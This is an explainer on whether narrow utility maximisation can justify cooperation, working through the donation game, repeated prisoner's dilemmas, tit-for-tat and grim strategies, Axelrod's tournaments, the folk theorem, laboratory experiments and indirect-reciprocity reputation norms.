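# Whether narrow utility maximisation can justify building networks, relationships and cooperation

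## What would it take to justify cooperation by narrow utility maximisation?

An agent that maximises utility gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, based on how well the outcome serves the agent's goal. It then takes the action it expects to produce the highest utility. Economists use this scheme to model people and firms, and AI researchers use it to design systems that pursue goals. Cooperation is awkward to justify this way. Helping a partner, keeping a promise or getting to know people in another trade takes time and resources now, while the benefit comes later, if at all, and goes partly to others.

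Thomas Hobbes built a political theory on this problem in *Leviathan* (1651), long before anyone treated it mathematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the reasoning with two people who agree to help build each other's houses. Once the first house is built, its owner can break the promise and benefit from the other's labour without helping in return. The other person can foresee this, and so has reason not to help in the first place. Hobbes concluded that people need a government strong enough to punish anyone who breaks a promise. But courts cannot enforce many agreements, and in those cases the parties' reasons to cooperate have to come from their own goals.

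### What utility can contain

In 1938, Paul Samuelson redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more likely. The word suggests pleasure or money, and economists influenced by Jeremy Bentham had once taken it to measure psychological satisfaction. Under Samuelson's definition, the same mathematics covers a person, a bee, a firm or a country. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the utilities matters, so an agent that assigns three outcomes utilities of 3, 2 and 1 has the same preferences as one that assigns them 7,326, 12.6 and minus a million.

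Outcomes are rarely certain, so an agent usually has to work with expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarises the theory as an instruction to choose the act with the highest expected utility. A favour that brings 10 units of utility with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 3. It is worth doing if the effort reduces the agent's utility by 2, but not if it reduces it by 4, so the sizes of the numbers matter here. According to Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, this theory underlies both the economist's model of a rational person and the standard design of goal-directed AI, where the utility function often has another name, such as "reward function" or "objective function".

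None of this requires the agent to be selfish. The encyclopedia's article on game theory gives the example of two saints who care little for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogota, and an aid agency asks each to nominate a city. The agency will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Whichever city the other names, each saint gets more food to the children she cares about by naming her own. So both do, and the agency gives the smallest sum. The problem comes from the difference between their goals, which generosity towards third parties does not remove.

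### One round with a stranger

The simplest model of the problem is the donation game. An agent can pay a cost c to give another agent a benefit b, where b is larger than c. An agent that pays cooperates; one that keeps its c defects. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) treats the game as the benchmark for studying how cooperation evolves, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses it to test agents built on language models, with c = 1 and b = 5. If two agents face each other with those numbers and decide at the same time, each has these payoffs:

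| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps** | 4 | −1 |
| **Agent refuses** | 5 | 0 |

If the other agent helps, refusing brings 5 and helping brings 4. If the other refuses, refusing brings 0 and helping brings −1. Either way, the agent does better by refusing, because it saves the cost of helping, which is 1. Game theorists say that refusing strictly dominates helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that in games of this shape, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. It does not have to guess what the other will do or assume that the other is rational.

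Both agents therefore refuse and get nothing, although they would get 4 each if both helped. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual help is not, because either agent could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by refusing. The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and Albert Tucker then presented as a story about two suspects and a prosecutor.

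Letting the agents talk first does not help, because an agent that believes the other's promise still gains 1 by breaking its own. Letting one agent move first while the other watches does not help either, because the second mover can take the 5 and give nothing back. Raising the benefit does not remove the incentive to refuse, since refusing still saves 1 even with b = 100. The values of b and c do determine how much the pair loses by not cooperating. *Simple evolution* examines the hard end of the range, where the cost is close to the benefit. With b = 1 and c = 0.95, mutual help earns each agent only 0.05 a round, while an agent that defects on a helper gains an extra 0.95.

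A decent agent would give the other's benefit some weight w beside its own payoff. It would then help whenever wb exceeds c, which with b = 5 and c = 1 means any weight above 0.2. But this changes the agent. The table should already contain everything the agent cares about, so if concern for the other belongs there, the numbers were wrong and the two were never in a dilemma. The encyclopedia's article on game theory criticises this move as a disguised way of changing the subject. The original agent, with the original payoffs, is still in the dilemma.

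The result depends on there being a single, anonymous round, so the partner has no later chance to return or withhold help and nobody else finds out what the agent did. If the agent plays repeatedly with the same partner, or if others learn how it has behaved, it may lose more by refusing than the 1 it saves.

### A favour as an investment

When a favour has later benefits, an agent can weigh them against the immediate loss. Suppose a favour lowers the agent's utility by 1 now but raises it by 0.3 in every later period, perhaps because the friend passes on useful news. Two agents with the same goal and the same beliefs about the friend can still decide differently if they have different horizons, meaning how far ahead they count consequences. An agent that counts three later periods expects a return of 0.9 and refuses, while one that counts four expects 1.2 and agrees.

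Most agents also care less about a payoff the further off it is. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff two periods away gets the weight δ², one three periods away δ³, and so on. With an endless future, the favour returns

0.3δ + 0.3δ² + 0.3δ³ + … = 0.3δ / (1 − δ).

This exceeds the cost of 1 when δ is greater than 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Horizon and discounting also work together, as a few values show:

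| δ | Return over an endless future | Later periods needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | no limit | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | never enough |

At δ = 0.8 the favour yields a net gain, but only after nine periods, so even an agent that looked eight periods ahead would turn it down.

The discount factor δ can represent the chance that the dealings continue for another period, as well as the agent's patience. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) uses it in the first sense, which makes the expected number of rounds 1/(1 − δ). At the threshold of 0.77, that is about 4.3 rounds: the present one, in which the agent makes a sacrifice, and 3.3 later ones, whose gains of 0.3 each just make up for it. John Nash recognised this equivalence very early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the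 prisoner's dilemma describes his comments on a draft of Flood's report, in which he remarked that an indefinitely repeated game can be treated as having either a fixed chance of ending or a fixed rate of interest. The agent's patience and the stability of its circumstances therefore enter the calculation in the same way, so the risk of losing a partner reduces even a perfectly patient agent's reason to invest, just as impatience would.

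Doubts about the friend make cooperation even harder to justify. If there is a one in five chance that the friend will never return anything, the expected return drops to 0.24 a period. Four undiscounted periods then bring only 0.96, and δ has to exceed about 0.81.

Economists call what the agent acquires here social capital, meaning the stock of relationships, trust and standing from which an agent can draw later benefits. *An Economic Approach to Social Capital* (Glaeser, Laibson and Sacerdote) treats a person's social capital much like the favour above, as an investment that takes time now and brings returns later, with a discount factor and a known last period. Others use the term for something that belongs to a whole community. *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (Jackson, 2017) sorts the many definitions into seven kinds. Two of these come up often in arguments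 about cooperation: favour capital, the ability to exchange favours and deal safely through repeated contact, and reputation capital, other people's belief that one is reliable.

Kenneth Arrow doubted that "capital" was the right word. Capital implies a deliberate sacrifice now for a later benefit, and Arrow held that people build their social networks for reasons other than economic value. Jackson disagrees, pointing out that people ration the favours they ask of friends because they may need a bigger one later, and that students pay high fees for business school partly to meet their classmates. Jackson adds that capital need not begin as a deliberate investment. A tree planted for its beauty still counts as capital if its bark later turns out to yield a drug. The first two examples show that some people invest in relationships on purpose. The tree example supports using the word "capital",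 but with it Jackson partly concedes Arrow's point about motive. If many valuable friendships began with no thought of return, their value is not evidence that a calculating agent would have formed them.

### Three ways for a calculation to be narrow

People who complain that a calculation is narrow can mean quite different things by it.

Utility maximisation may be narrow because it counts only near-term payoffs. The agent that stopped at three periods has this fault, which can be corrected by counting payoffs further ahead.

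Utility maximisation may be narrow in content, counting only the agent's own payoffs. The sums above leave out what the favour was worth to the friend. If it was worth 3 to the friend, and the agent gave that half the weight of its own payoffs, the favour would bring 1.5 immediately and be justified without any future benefit. To widen the content in this way, the agent has to care about what the other party cares about. The saints each cared about a great many people, but neither cared about the children the other was trying to feed.

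Utility maximisation may also be narrow in method, weighing each act alone. Suppose the two house-builders will never deal with each other again and nobody will hear how it ended. The owner of the finished house would then refuse to spend the summer on the neighbour's, because the work would bring the owner nothing. Yet both would have been better off with a plan to build both houses than with a plan to build neither, and the neighbour might have gone ahead with someone known to stick to such plans. A longer horizon would not change the owner's decision, since there are no later benefits to count. Philosophers still dispute whether a rational agent can judge plans or dispositions, and then act on them even when another act, judged alone, would bring more utility.

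The three faults can easily occur separately. A firm may plan for decades but count only its own profit, and a charity worker may care about everyone alive but still reconsider every promise whenever breaking it would do slightly more good. So a defence of cooperation has to say which kind of narrowness it addresses. A proof that patient agents benefit from repeated dealings answers the complaint about horizon, but it doesn't resolve the house-builder's case.

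### From paying to being reliable

The case for cooperation also tends to run together three claims that need separate support:

- Cooperation pays over time.
- An agent that maximises its utility would therefore choose to cooperate.
- Such an agent would remain a reliable partner.

A narrow utility maximiser may not choose to cooperate even when cooperation would be beneficial. In the donation game, for example, each agent gets 4 if both help and nothing if both refuse. Yet each refuses, because the gain depends on what both do and each controls only its own move. Even when the return does reach the agent that helped, a maximiser will help only if it foresees that return, has a horizon long enough to include it, and has no better option. At δ = 0.8 the favour nets 0.2, so a maximiser that can net 0.5 by spending the same afternoon on something else will do that instead.

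Reliability is harder to justify. Suppose the agent did the favour when the future looked open. It then learns that the friend is moving away in three periods, and the friend asks for another favour on the same terms. The returns now add up to only 0.9, so the agent refuses, though its goal and its way of calculating have not changed. A friend who understood this from the start would have reason to hold something back. If that cut the return from 0.3 to 0.2 a period, even the first favour would be worth doing only if δ exceeded 0.83. Doubts about whether the agent will stay reliable can therefore undermine the claim that cooperation is worthwhile.

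## When does cooperating with the same partner pay?

In the favour example, the friend's news kept arriving after the agent had done the favour. But most partners decide each time whether to return help, and a partner that also maximises its own utility will do so only when that serves its goal. If the same two agents meet repeatedly, each can make its help depend on what the other did before. Researchers call this direct reciprocity, which means helping someone because they can return the help. Agents that count only their own utility can still have reason to practise it if they plan far enough beyond the current round.

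### The threat to stop helping

Two agents play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both follow grim trigger, or grim for short, which means they help in every round until someone refuses, then never help again.

If neither agent ever refuses, each gains b − c = 2 in every round. Its expected total is

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

An agent that refuses today gets 3, because the partner is still helping. From the next round on the partner refuses, so the agent can do no better than refuse as well, and it gets nothing more. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means when δ is at least one third. The same steps work for any benefit and cost:

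(b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b
b − c ≥ b − δb
δ ≥ c/b.

A δ of one third is a low threshold. The pair then expects 1.5 rounds in total, or half a round after the present one. That is enough because refusing saves 1 now but gives up 2 in each later round, an expected loss of 1. With b = 5, the threshold falls to 0.2, or 1.25 expected rounds. In the hard case of b = 1 and c = 0.95, it rises to 0.95, or 20 expected rounds.

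An agent also gains nothing by waiting a few rounds and then refusing, because the expected number of remaining rounds is always the same, and so is the calculation. The threat is also believable, because once both agents expect refusal, neither can gain by helping alone. The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by departing from it at any point, even after someone has already broken it. Since a partner can do nothing worse than refuse for ever, no other threat would support steady mutual help at a lower δ.

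### Forgiveness and mistakes

One weakness of Grim is that a single accidental refusal ends all help. If each agent refuses by accident in one round out of a hundred, the pair has only about a 37 per cent chance of still cooperating after 50 rounds.

Tit-for-tat is a more forgiving rule. An agent following it helps in the first round, then copies its partner's previous move. According to *Game theory in biology*, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah briefly mentioned it in a 1965 book on experiments with pairs of students. An agent that refuses to help a tit-for-tat partner once and then resumes helping saves 1 today but loses the partner's help, worth 3, in the next round. The refusal leaves it worse off if 3δ is more than 1, so the threshold for δ is again c/b, even though the punishment lasts only one round.

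Two agents that both use tit-for-tat still handle mistakes badly. If one refuses by accident, its partner refuses in the next round, the first agent copies that refusal, and they keep taking turns refusing. Each alternates between getting 3 and −1, an average of 1 a round instead of 2, until another mistake breaks the pattern. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, attribute this weakness to the rule being quick to retaliate and not generous.

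A maximiser would also have trouble following tit-for-tat. When a tit-for-tat partner has just refused by accident, the agent can retaliate and get 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, or overlook the refusal and get 2 in every round. Overlooking it is better whenever δ exceeds c/b. So if the future matters enough to make helping worthwhile, a maximiser that knew its partner's rule would not carry out the threat to retaliate, which means that tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect.

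Win-stay-lose-shift avoids that problem if agents are patient enough. An agent using this rule repeats its last move after a good payoff (3 or 2) and changes it after a bad one (0 or −1). It therefore helps if both agents made the same move in the previous round and refuses if they made different moves. After one accidental refusal, both agents refuse once and then both help again. But this short punishment reduces the refuser's payoff by only 2 in the next round, so it deters refusal only if δ is at least c/(b − c), which is one half here. An agent using the rule also does poorly against a partner that never helps, because it helps every second round and loses 1 each time.

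### What Axelrod's tournaments did and did not establish

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, 14 researchers submitted programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). Each program played 200 rounds against each of the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. A program earned 3 points a round for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points a match, 4 more than the runner-up. After publishing his analysis, Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 programs and match lengths that the entrants did not know in advance, and tit-for-tat won again.

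Axelrod concluded that a successful player should not be the first to defect, should answer defection promptly but then forgive it, and should neither envy the other's score nor try to be too clever. The advice about envy follows from the winning strategy, tit-for-tat, which defects only after its partner has and so can never outscore that partner. It won on total points by doing fairly well with many partners. Total points are the right measure for a maximiser whose goal is its own payoff, since beating the partner adds nothing to its utility.

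The result depends on the tournament's format and entrants. Rapoport and his co-authors rescored the first tournament as a two-stage contest, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the contests and another program won 30 per cent. When they matched only the eight programs that never defected first, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

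In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs from that tournament working again and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so with different luck Axelrod might have announced another winner. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem random or mostly defect. When the researchers gave every move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, Borufsen's program finished ahead of tit-for-tat, though only in tenth place. They then added 209 newer strategies, and the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th. In an earlier contest among 176 strategies, reported in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's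 Dilemma*, tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 runs.

The original field suited tit-for-tat unusually well. Knight and his colleagues found that its programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. They attributed this to entrants who knew the first result and designed programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat. Glynatsi and her co-authors ran more than 45,000 tournaments, with fields of varying size drawn at random from 195 strategies, and no strategy did well in all conditions. The most successful cooperated about as often as the field as a whole, and some cleverness and a little envy helped. A maximiser therefore has to know or guess what sort of partners it will meet, and can't adopt tit-for-tat simply because it won.

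### What the folk theorem leaves open

The folk theorem is a general result in game theory about long relationships. When a pattern of play gives each agent a higher average payoff than it could secure if the other did its worst, some equilibrium produces those payoffs, provided the agents are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version, in which the agents also have reason to carry out their threats. This version always holds for two agents. In the proof, if either departs from the pattern, each keeps the other's payoff as low as it can for a set number of rounds. With more than two agents, the proof needs a further condition on the payoffs, which makes it possible to reward those that carry out a punishment.

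In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent can always secure 0 per round by refusing to help. Both agents do better than this if they help each other every round, which gives them 2 each. They also both do better if one helps every round and the other helps every second round, although the more generous agent then averages only 0.5 and its partner 2.5. If the only alternative is that all help ends, the generous agent does better to accept this arrangement.

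Permanent refusal to help is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. Against a partner that will never help, helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 each time and brings nothing in return. So patience makes cooperation possible, but the folk theorem doesn't imply that two maximisers will cooperate, even if both know the theorem and the values of b, c and δ. Economists often assume that agents will settle on an equilibrium that is good for both, but a maximiser deciding whether to help in the first round needs some evidence for that assumption.

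How much evidence it needs can be worked out by supposing that the partner uses either grim, with probability p, or a rule of always refusing. If the agent uses grim, it expects 2/(1 − δ) from a grim partner and −1 from one that always refuses. If it always refuses, it gets 3 and 0. The two choices are equally good when

p = (1 − δ) / 2δ.

At δ = 1/3, the agent has to be certain that its partner will cooperate. At δ = 1/2 it needs 50 per cent confidence, and at δ = 0.9 less than 6 per cent. Cooperation at the c/b threshold is therefore possible only between agents that fully trust each other's plans, and agents with ordinary doubts need a higher δ.

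### How people play when the end is uncertain

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on how people play these games. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma for money with the same partner, knowing the chance (δ) of another round, until a random draw ended the game. They then started again with someone else, so they could learn from experience. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants, across 32 combinations of payoffs and δ.

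The paper uses these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round at various values of δ. One set of estimates is for a game equivalent to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The confidence column below comes from the formula for p.

| δ | Expected rounds | Confidence needed | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation in the fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 1.1 | certainty is not enough | 49% | 20% |
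| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 9.5 | 6% | 62% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ, the probability of another round. Raising it from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 in the fifteenth. This probably explains why the prospect of future rounds made little difference in the earliest experiments, where people played only one repeated game under each set of conditions.

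Across all the designs, 49 per cent of participants cooperated at the start of their seventh game if cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14 per cent if it was not. The gap is large and in the direction the theory predicts, but about half of the participants still defected when a profitable partnership was possible. Much of the variation comes from the risk of being exploited. In one design, δ was 0.875, the loss from cooperating with a defector was a third of the value of mutual cooperation, and cooperation was very high. In another, δ was 0.75, the loss was eight times the value of mutual cooperation, and hardly anyone cooperated. Mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in both designs, but to justify cooperating, a participant needed to be about 5 per cent confident in the partner in the first and 80 per cent in the second.

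The participants seem to cooperate for much the same reasons as a maximiser with a reasonably long horizon would. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which people could make one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated more when the game might continue. In games where cooperation was an equilibrium, people who gave away more money in a separate task were no more likely to cooperate than others. In one study, most participants said their motive was to earn the most points in the long run.

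Most players used simple rules. Always defecting, grim and tit-for-tat together made up a majority of the strategies in 15 of 17 sets of conditions, while win-stay-lose-shift was rare despite its theoretical merits. Mistakes made players more forgiving. In an experiment where a computer reversed one choice in eight, rules that overlooked a defection or returned to cooperation after one accounted for 74 per cent of play, up from 47 per cent without the reversals. Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had opened that way.

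*Facing the Grim Truth*, a more recent study by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, replaced the human partner with a computer. Differences in cognitive ability predicted how close people came to the best strategy, and other personal differences predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation. That bias is unlikely to come from concern for the partner's earnings, because a computer has no use for money. Some of the cooperation in experiments with human partners may therefore come from habit or inattention, and a careful maximiser might cooperate less.

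### When both agents can see the last round

The argument for cooperation no longer holds if the agents know when their dealings will end. Suppose they know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, neither has any future help to lose, so both refuse. In the ninth, each knows that the other will refuse in the tenth whatever happens now, so both refuse again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Two maximisers that reason this way refuse in all ten rounds and get nothing, although ten rounds of mutual help would have brought each 20.

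With δ = 0.9 the agents also expect ten rounds, but they can sustain help because another round is always likely enough to make the relationship worth protecting. The expected length of the relationship is therefore not the problem. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared games with a random end to games with a fixed number of rounds and found more cooperation with the random end, even when the expected lengths were equal. A later experiment on contributions to a common fund found no such difference in overall contributions, though they fell more between the first and last rounds when people knew which round was last.

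Backward induction also requires each agent to be certain that the other is a maximiser. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) examines the effect of a little doubt. Suppose an agent is a maximiser, but its partner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent can only play tit-for-tat. If the agent refuses to help a partner that has been helping, it reveals that it is a maximiser. Both then know they are maximisers, so backward induction applies, and the agent gets at most 3 from the refusal and nothing afterwards. If the agent behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, the partner remains unsure.

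The partner has good reason to cooperate. With 100 rounds left, it can help until the agent first refuses and then stop. There is a 10 per cent chance that the agent really is a tit-for-tat player, in which case the partner earns 200. Otherwise, the partner loses at most 1. Its expected payoff is therefore at least 19, compared with zero from mutual refusal.

Kreps and his co-authors worked out how long the pretence must last. With b = 3, c = 1 and 10 per cent doubt, their formula implies that the agent will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 52 rounds remain. With 1 per cent doubt, the threshold is 502 rounds. These thresholds don't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds with 10 per cent doubt, the agent imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 948. In any equilibrium that the two could not both improve on, they help each other until about that point. The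 bounds are loose, so cooperation could well last longer.

Cooperation can be worthwhile even when the partner knows that it faces a maximiser, as long as the agent isn't sure that the partner knows. Uncertainty about the number of rounds can have the same effect. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation In Repeated Games*, proved that an exponentially small departure from shared knowledge of the final round is enough to make cooperation possible.

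But the kind of doubt matters. If the partner suspects only that the agent might enjoy mutual help, and the agent has no such suspicion about the partner, both refuse throughout. If each suspects this of the other, they can cooperate for most of the game, but permanent refusal is still an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that any outcome the folk theorem allows in an endless game can also be supported in a long finite one, given the right small doubt. So a maximiser in a long but finite relationship still needs to know which doubts its partner has.

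### How people play when they know the end

Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) tested the reputation model of Kreps and his co-authors in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. But experiments with a fixed number of rounds gave conflicting results on whether people learned to defect earlier, as backward induction implies, or later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel's *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) re-examined five earlier experiments and ran a new one with students at New York University. The students played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner and a known length of four or eight rounds.

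Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points a round and mutual defection 39. With the easy payoffs, a player who defected on a cooperator got 63 and left the other with 22. With the hard payoffs, the figures were 87 and 5. The table gives the results for games 16 to 30. It also shows how confident a player had to be that the partner would use grim before using grim was better than always defecting.

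| Payoffs and length | Confidence needed | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

The last column shows the endgame effect, the breakdown of cooperation when the agents can anticipate the last round. The first-round figures fit less well with backward induction, which predicts no cooperation in any of the four conditions. They follow the confidence needed much more closely. The researchers chose payoffs so that the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same confidence, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. A longer game therefore seems to increase cooperation mainly by making a successful partnership more valuable. If people cooperated only because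 they could not reason back through eight rounds, the longer game should have had more cooperation even though both games required the same confidence.

With experience, most students learned to use what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy, which means cooperating until a chosen round as long as the partner does, then defecting. This explains much of the disagreement between the earlier experiments. Beginners often defected early and then tried to restore cooperation, so the average first defection could come later as they learned to play consistently. But among pairs that cooperated in the first round, cooperation broke down sooner as players gained experience. In the easy eight-round game, the most common breakdown point came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

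Cooperation can take a long time to break down. The researchers fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round condition, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent long after the point where the laboratory sessions had ended, although it was still falling. In the other three conditions it soon dropped below 10 per cent. Removing the most cooperative students from the simulations sped up the decline only a little, so a few committed cooperators, of the kind Kreps and his co-authors imagined, can explain only part of the delay.

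The same estimates give the best strategy for a maximiser that knew how these students played. In the hard eight-round game, it should have defected from the first round. In the easy one, by the last game of the session, it should have cooperated for the first four or five rounds and then defected.

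## When does it pay to help people one may not meet again?

An agent can benefit from helping someone it will never deal with again, because other people who find out can reward the help or punish a refusal. Researchers call helping for this kind of reward indirect reciprocity. For example, a hotel owner who looks after a tourist may never see that tourist again, but a good review can bring in other guests.

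### How often others have to find out

Suppose an agent plays the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 and has a new partner in every round. If it refuses to help, it saves 1. With probability q, its next partner hears of the refusal and refuses too, which costs the agent 3. After that, nobody remembers. Since the next round takes place only with probability δ, the expected loss is 3δq. For any benefit and cost, helping pays when

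δqb ≥ c
δq ≥ c/b.

At δ = 0.9, q has to be about 0.37 or more. If others always find out about a refusal, q is 1 and the condition becomes δ ≥ c/b, the same threshold as for two agents that keep meeting. Well-informed strangers can therefore give a maximiser as much reason to help as a regular partner does. If strangers hear of only half its refusals, the effect is the same as halving δ.

Longer memories make help easier to justify. If one known refusal ended all help for good, an agent that refused would save 1 now but risk losing 2 in each of nine expected later rounds, so a q of one in eighteen would be enough to justify helping. But, as with grim, one accidental refusal, or a false report of one, would then end all help.

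Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, found that reputation can sustain cooperation only if q, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, is greater than c/b, where c is the helper's loss and b is the recipient's gain. In their model, chance decides in each round whether an agent can give help or receive it. An agent that has refused to help may therefore be able to repair its reputation before it next needs help, which weakens the penalty for refusing. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 0.9 chance of another round, their formula requires q to be above 0.41, compared with a c/b of about 0.33.

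In their simulations, cooperation was less common in larger groups. On average, ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, and strategies with higher payoffs became more common. A helper lost a tenth of what the recipient gained. Over many generations, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Ten witnesses are half of the smallest group but only a tenth of the largest, so in a large group a cheat more often meets someone who doesn't know about the cheating.

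### Refusing to help a cheat

Nowak and Sigmund's agents track one another by image scoring. An agent's score rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses, whoever the other party is. Suppose Ana refuses to help an honest partner, and Ben then refuses to help Ana because of it. Ben's score falls just as Ana's did, so the next person he meets may refuse to help him. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge that agents who punish others this way put themselves at a disadvantage.

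For a maximiser, this loss defeats the purpose of the score. If δq is 0.5, Ben saves 1 by refusing but loses an expected 1.5, whether his partner is honest or a cheat, so he does better to help Ana. If everyone reasons like this, cheats get as much help as anyone else and have no reason to stop. If δq is below one third, Ben does better to refuse everybody. He can help honest partners and refuse cheats without losing anything only when δq is exactly one third. Mistakes can also undermine image scoring. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites several studies in which it failed to keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes did not give the help they had intended to give.

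The remedy is to judge a refusal by who was refused. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for social norms that do this successfully. In their model, every agent is in either good or bad standing, and a norm combines two rules. An assessment rule updates an agent's standing after each act, based on the act and both parties' standing. There are eight possible situations, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. An action rule determines whether the agent helps, given both parties' standing, which makes four situations and 16 possible rules. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* reports that only eight of the 4,096 combinations, known as the leading eight, sustained cooperation and resisted invasion both by agents that always refuse and by rare agents with any other action rule.

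| What the agent does | Standing under image scoring | Standing under the leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Helps someone in good standing | Good | Good |
| Refuses someone in good standing | Bad | Bad |
| Is in good standing and refuses someone in bad standing | Bad | Good |

Under any of these eight norms, Ben keeps his good standing when he refuses to help Ana, and he saves 1. Refusing an honest partner still loses him 3δq. A maximiser therefore has a reason to help honest partners and refuse cheats, which it could not have under image scoring. Ana can recover her standing by helping someone in good standing. The eight norms differ only in how they judge agents that help someone in bad standing, and agents in bad standing that refuse someone else in bad standing. According to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), all eight are stable if δ exceeds c/b when almost everyone knows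 everyone's standing. The formula above gives the same condition for q = 1.

These norms work well when the whole group shares one opinion of each agent. But if Chloe never heard what Ana did, she will think Ben refused an honest person, and she may refuse to help him. Someone who knows about Ana will then think Chloe has wronged Ben. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes how populations that rely on private observation can split into subgroups with little or no cooperation between them.

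Disagreement about reputations causes more trouble under some norms than others. Under Stern Judging, an agent loses its good standing if it helps a cheat, so people who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the agent, whether or not it helps. Under Simple Standing, helping is always good, so the same disagreement matters only after a refusal. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) cites a proof that, with private opinions and errors, Simple Standing can be stable and Stern Judging cannot.

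### When news travels from person to person

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only what has happened to it personally. Each agent helps others until someone refuses to help it, and from then on it refuses everyone. If one agent refuses to help, its partner starts refusing others, who then do the same, until the refusals reach the agent that started them.

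The number of refusers roughly doubles each round at first, so a much larger group needs only a somewhat higher δ. With b = 3, c = 1 and random pairs, the necessary δ is, by a rough calculation, about 0.89 for a group of 1,000 and 0.95 for a group of a million.

But this arrangement punishes everybody for one agent's refusal. In a group of 1,000, if one agent in a hundred always refuses, about ten start the collapse in the first round, whatever anyone else does. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes a proof that no other plan would sustain much cooperation in a large anonymous group. If each agent has a small independent chance of always refusing, average payoffs in any equilibrium are close to those of universal refusal, however patient the others are. One more refuser hardly changes how others behave, so a maximiser loses almost nothing by becoming one.

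Recognising partners is not enough to solve this if the agent meets each of them only rarely. It learns about one partner per round, so learning about everyone in a large group would take too long. If partners can gossip, sharing what they think of everybody else, the amount each agent learns in a round grows with the size of the group. Wolitzky reports that cooperation can then be an equilibrium again under fairly mild conditions.

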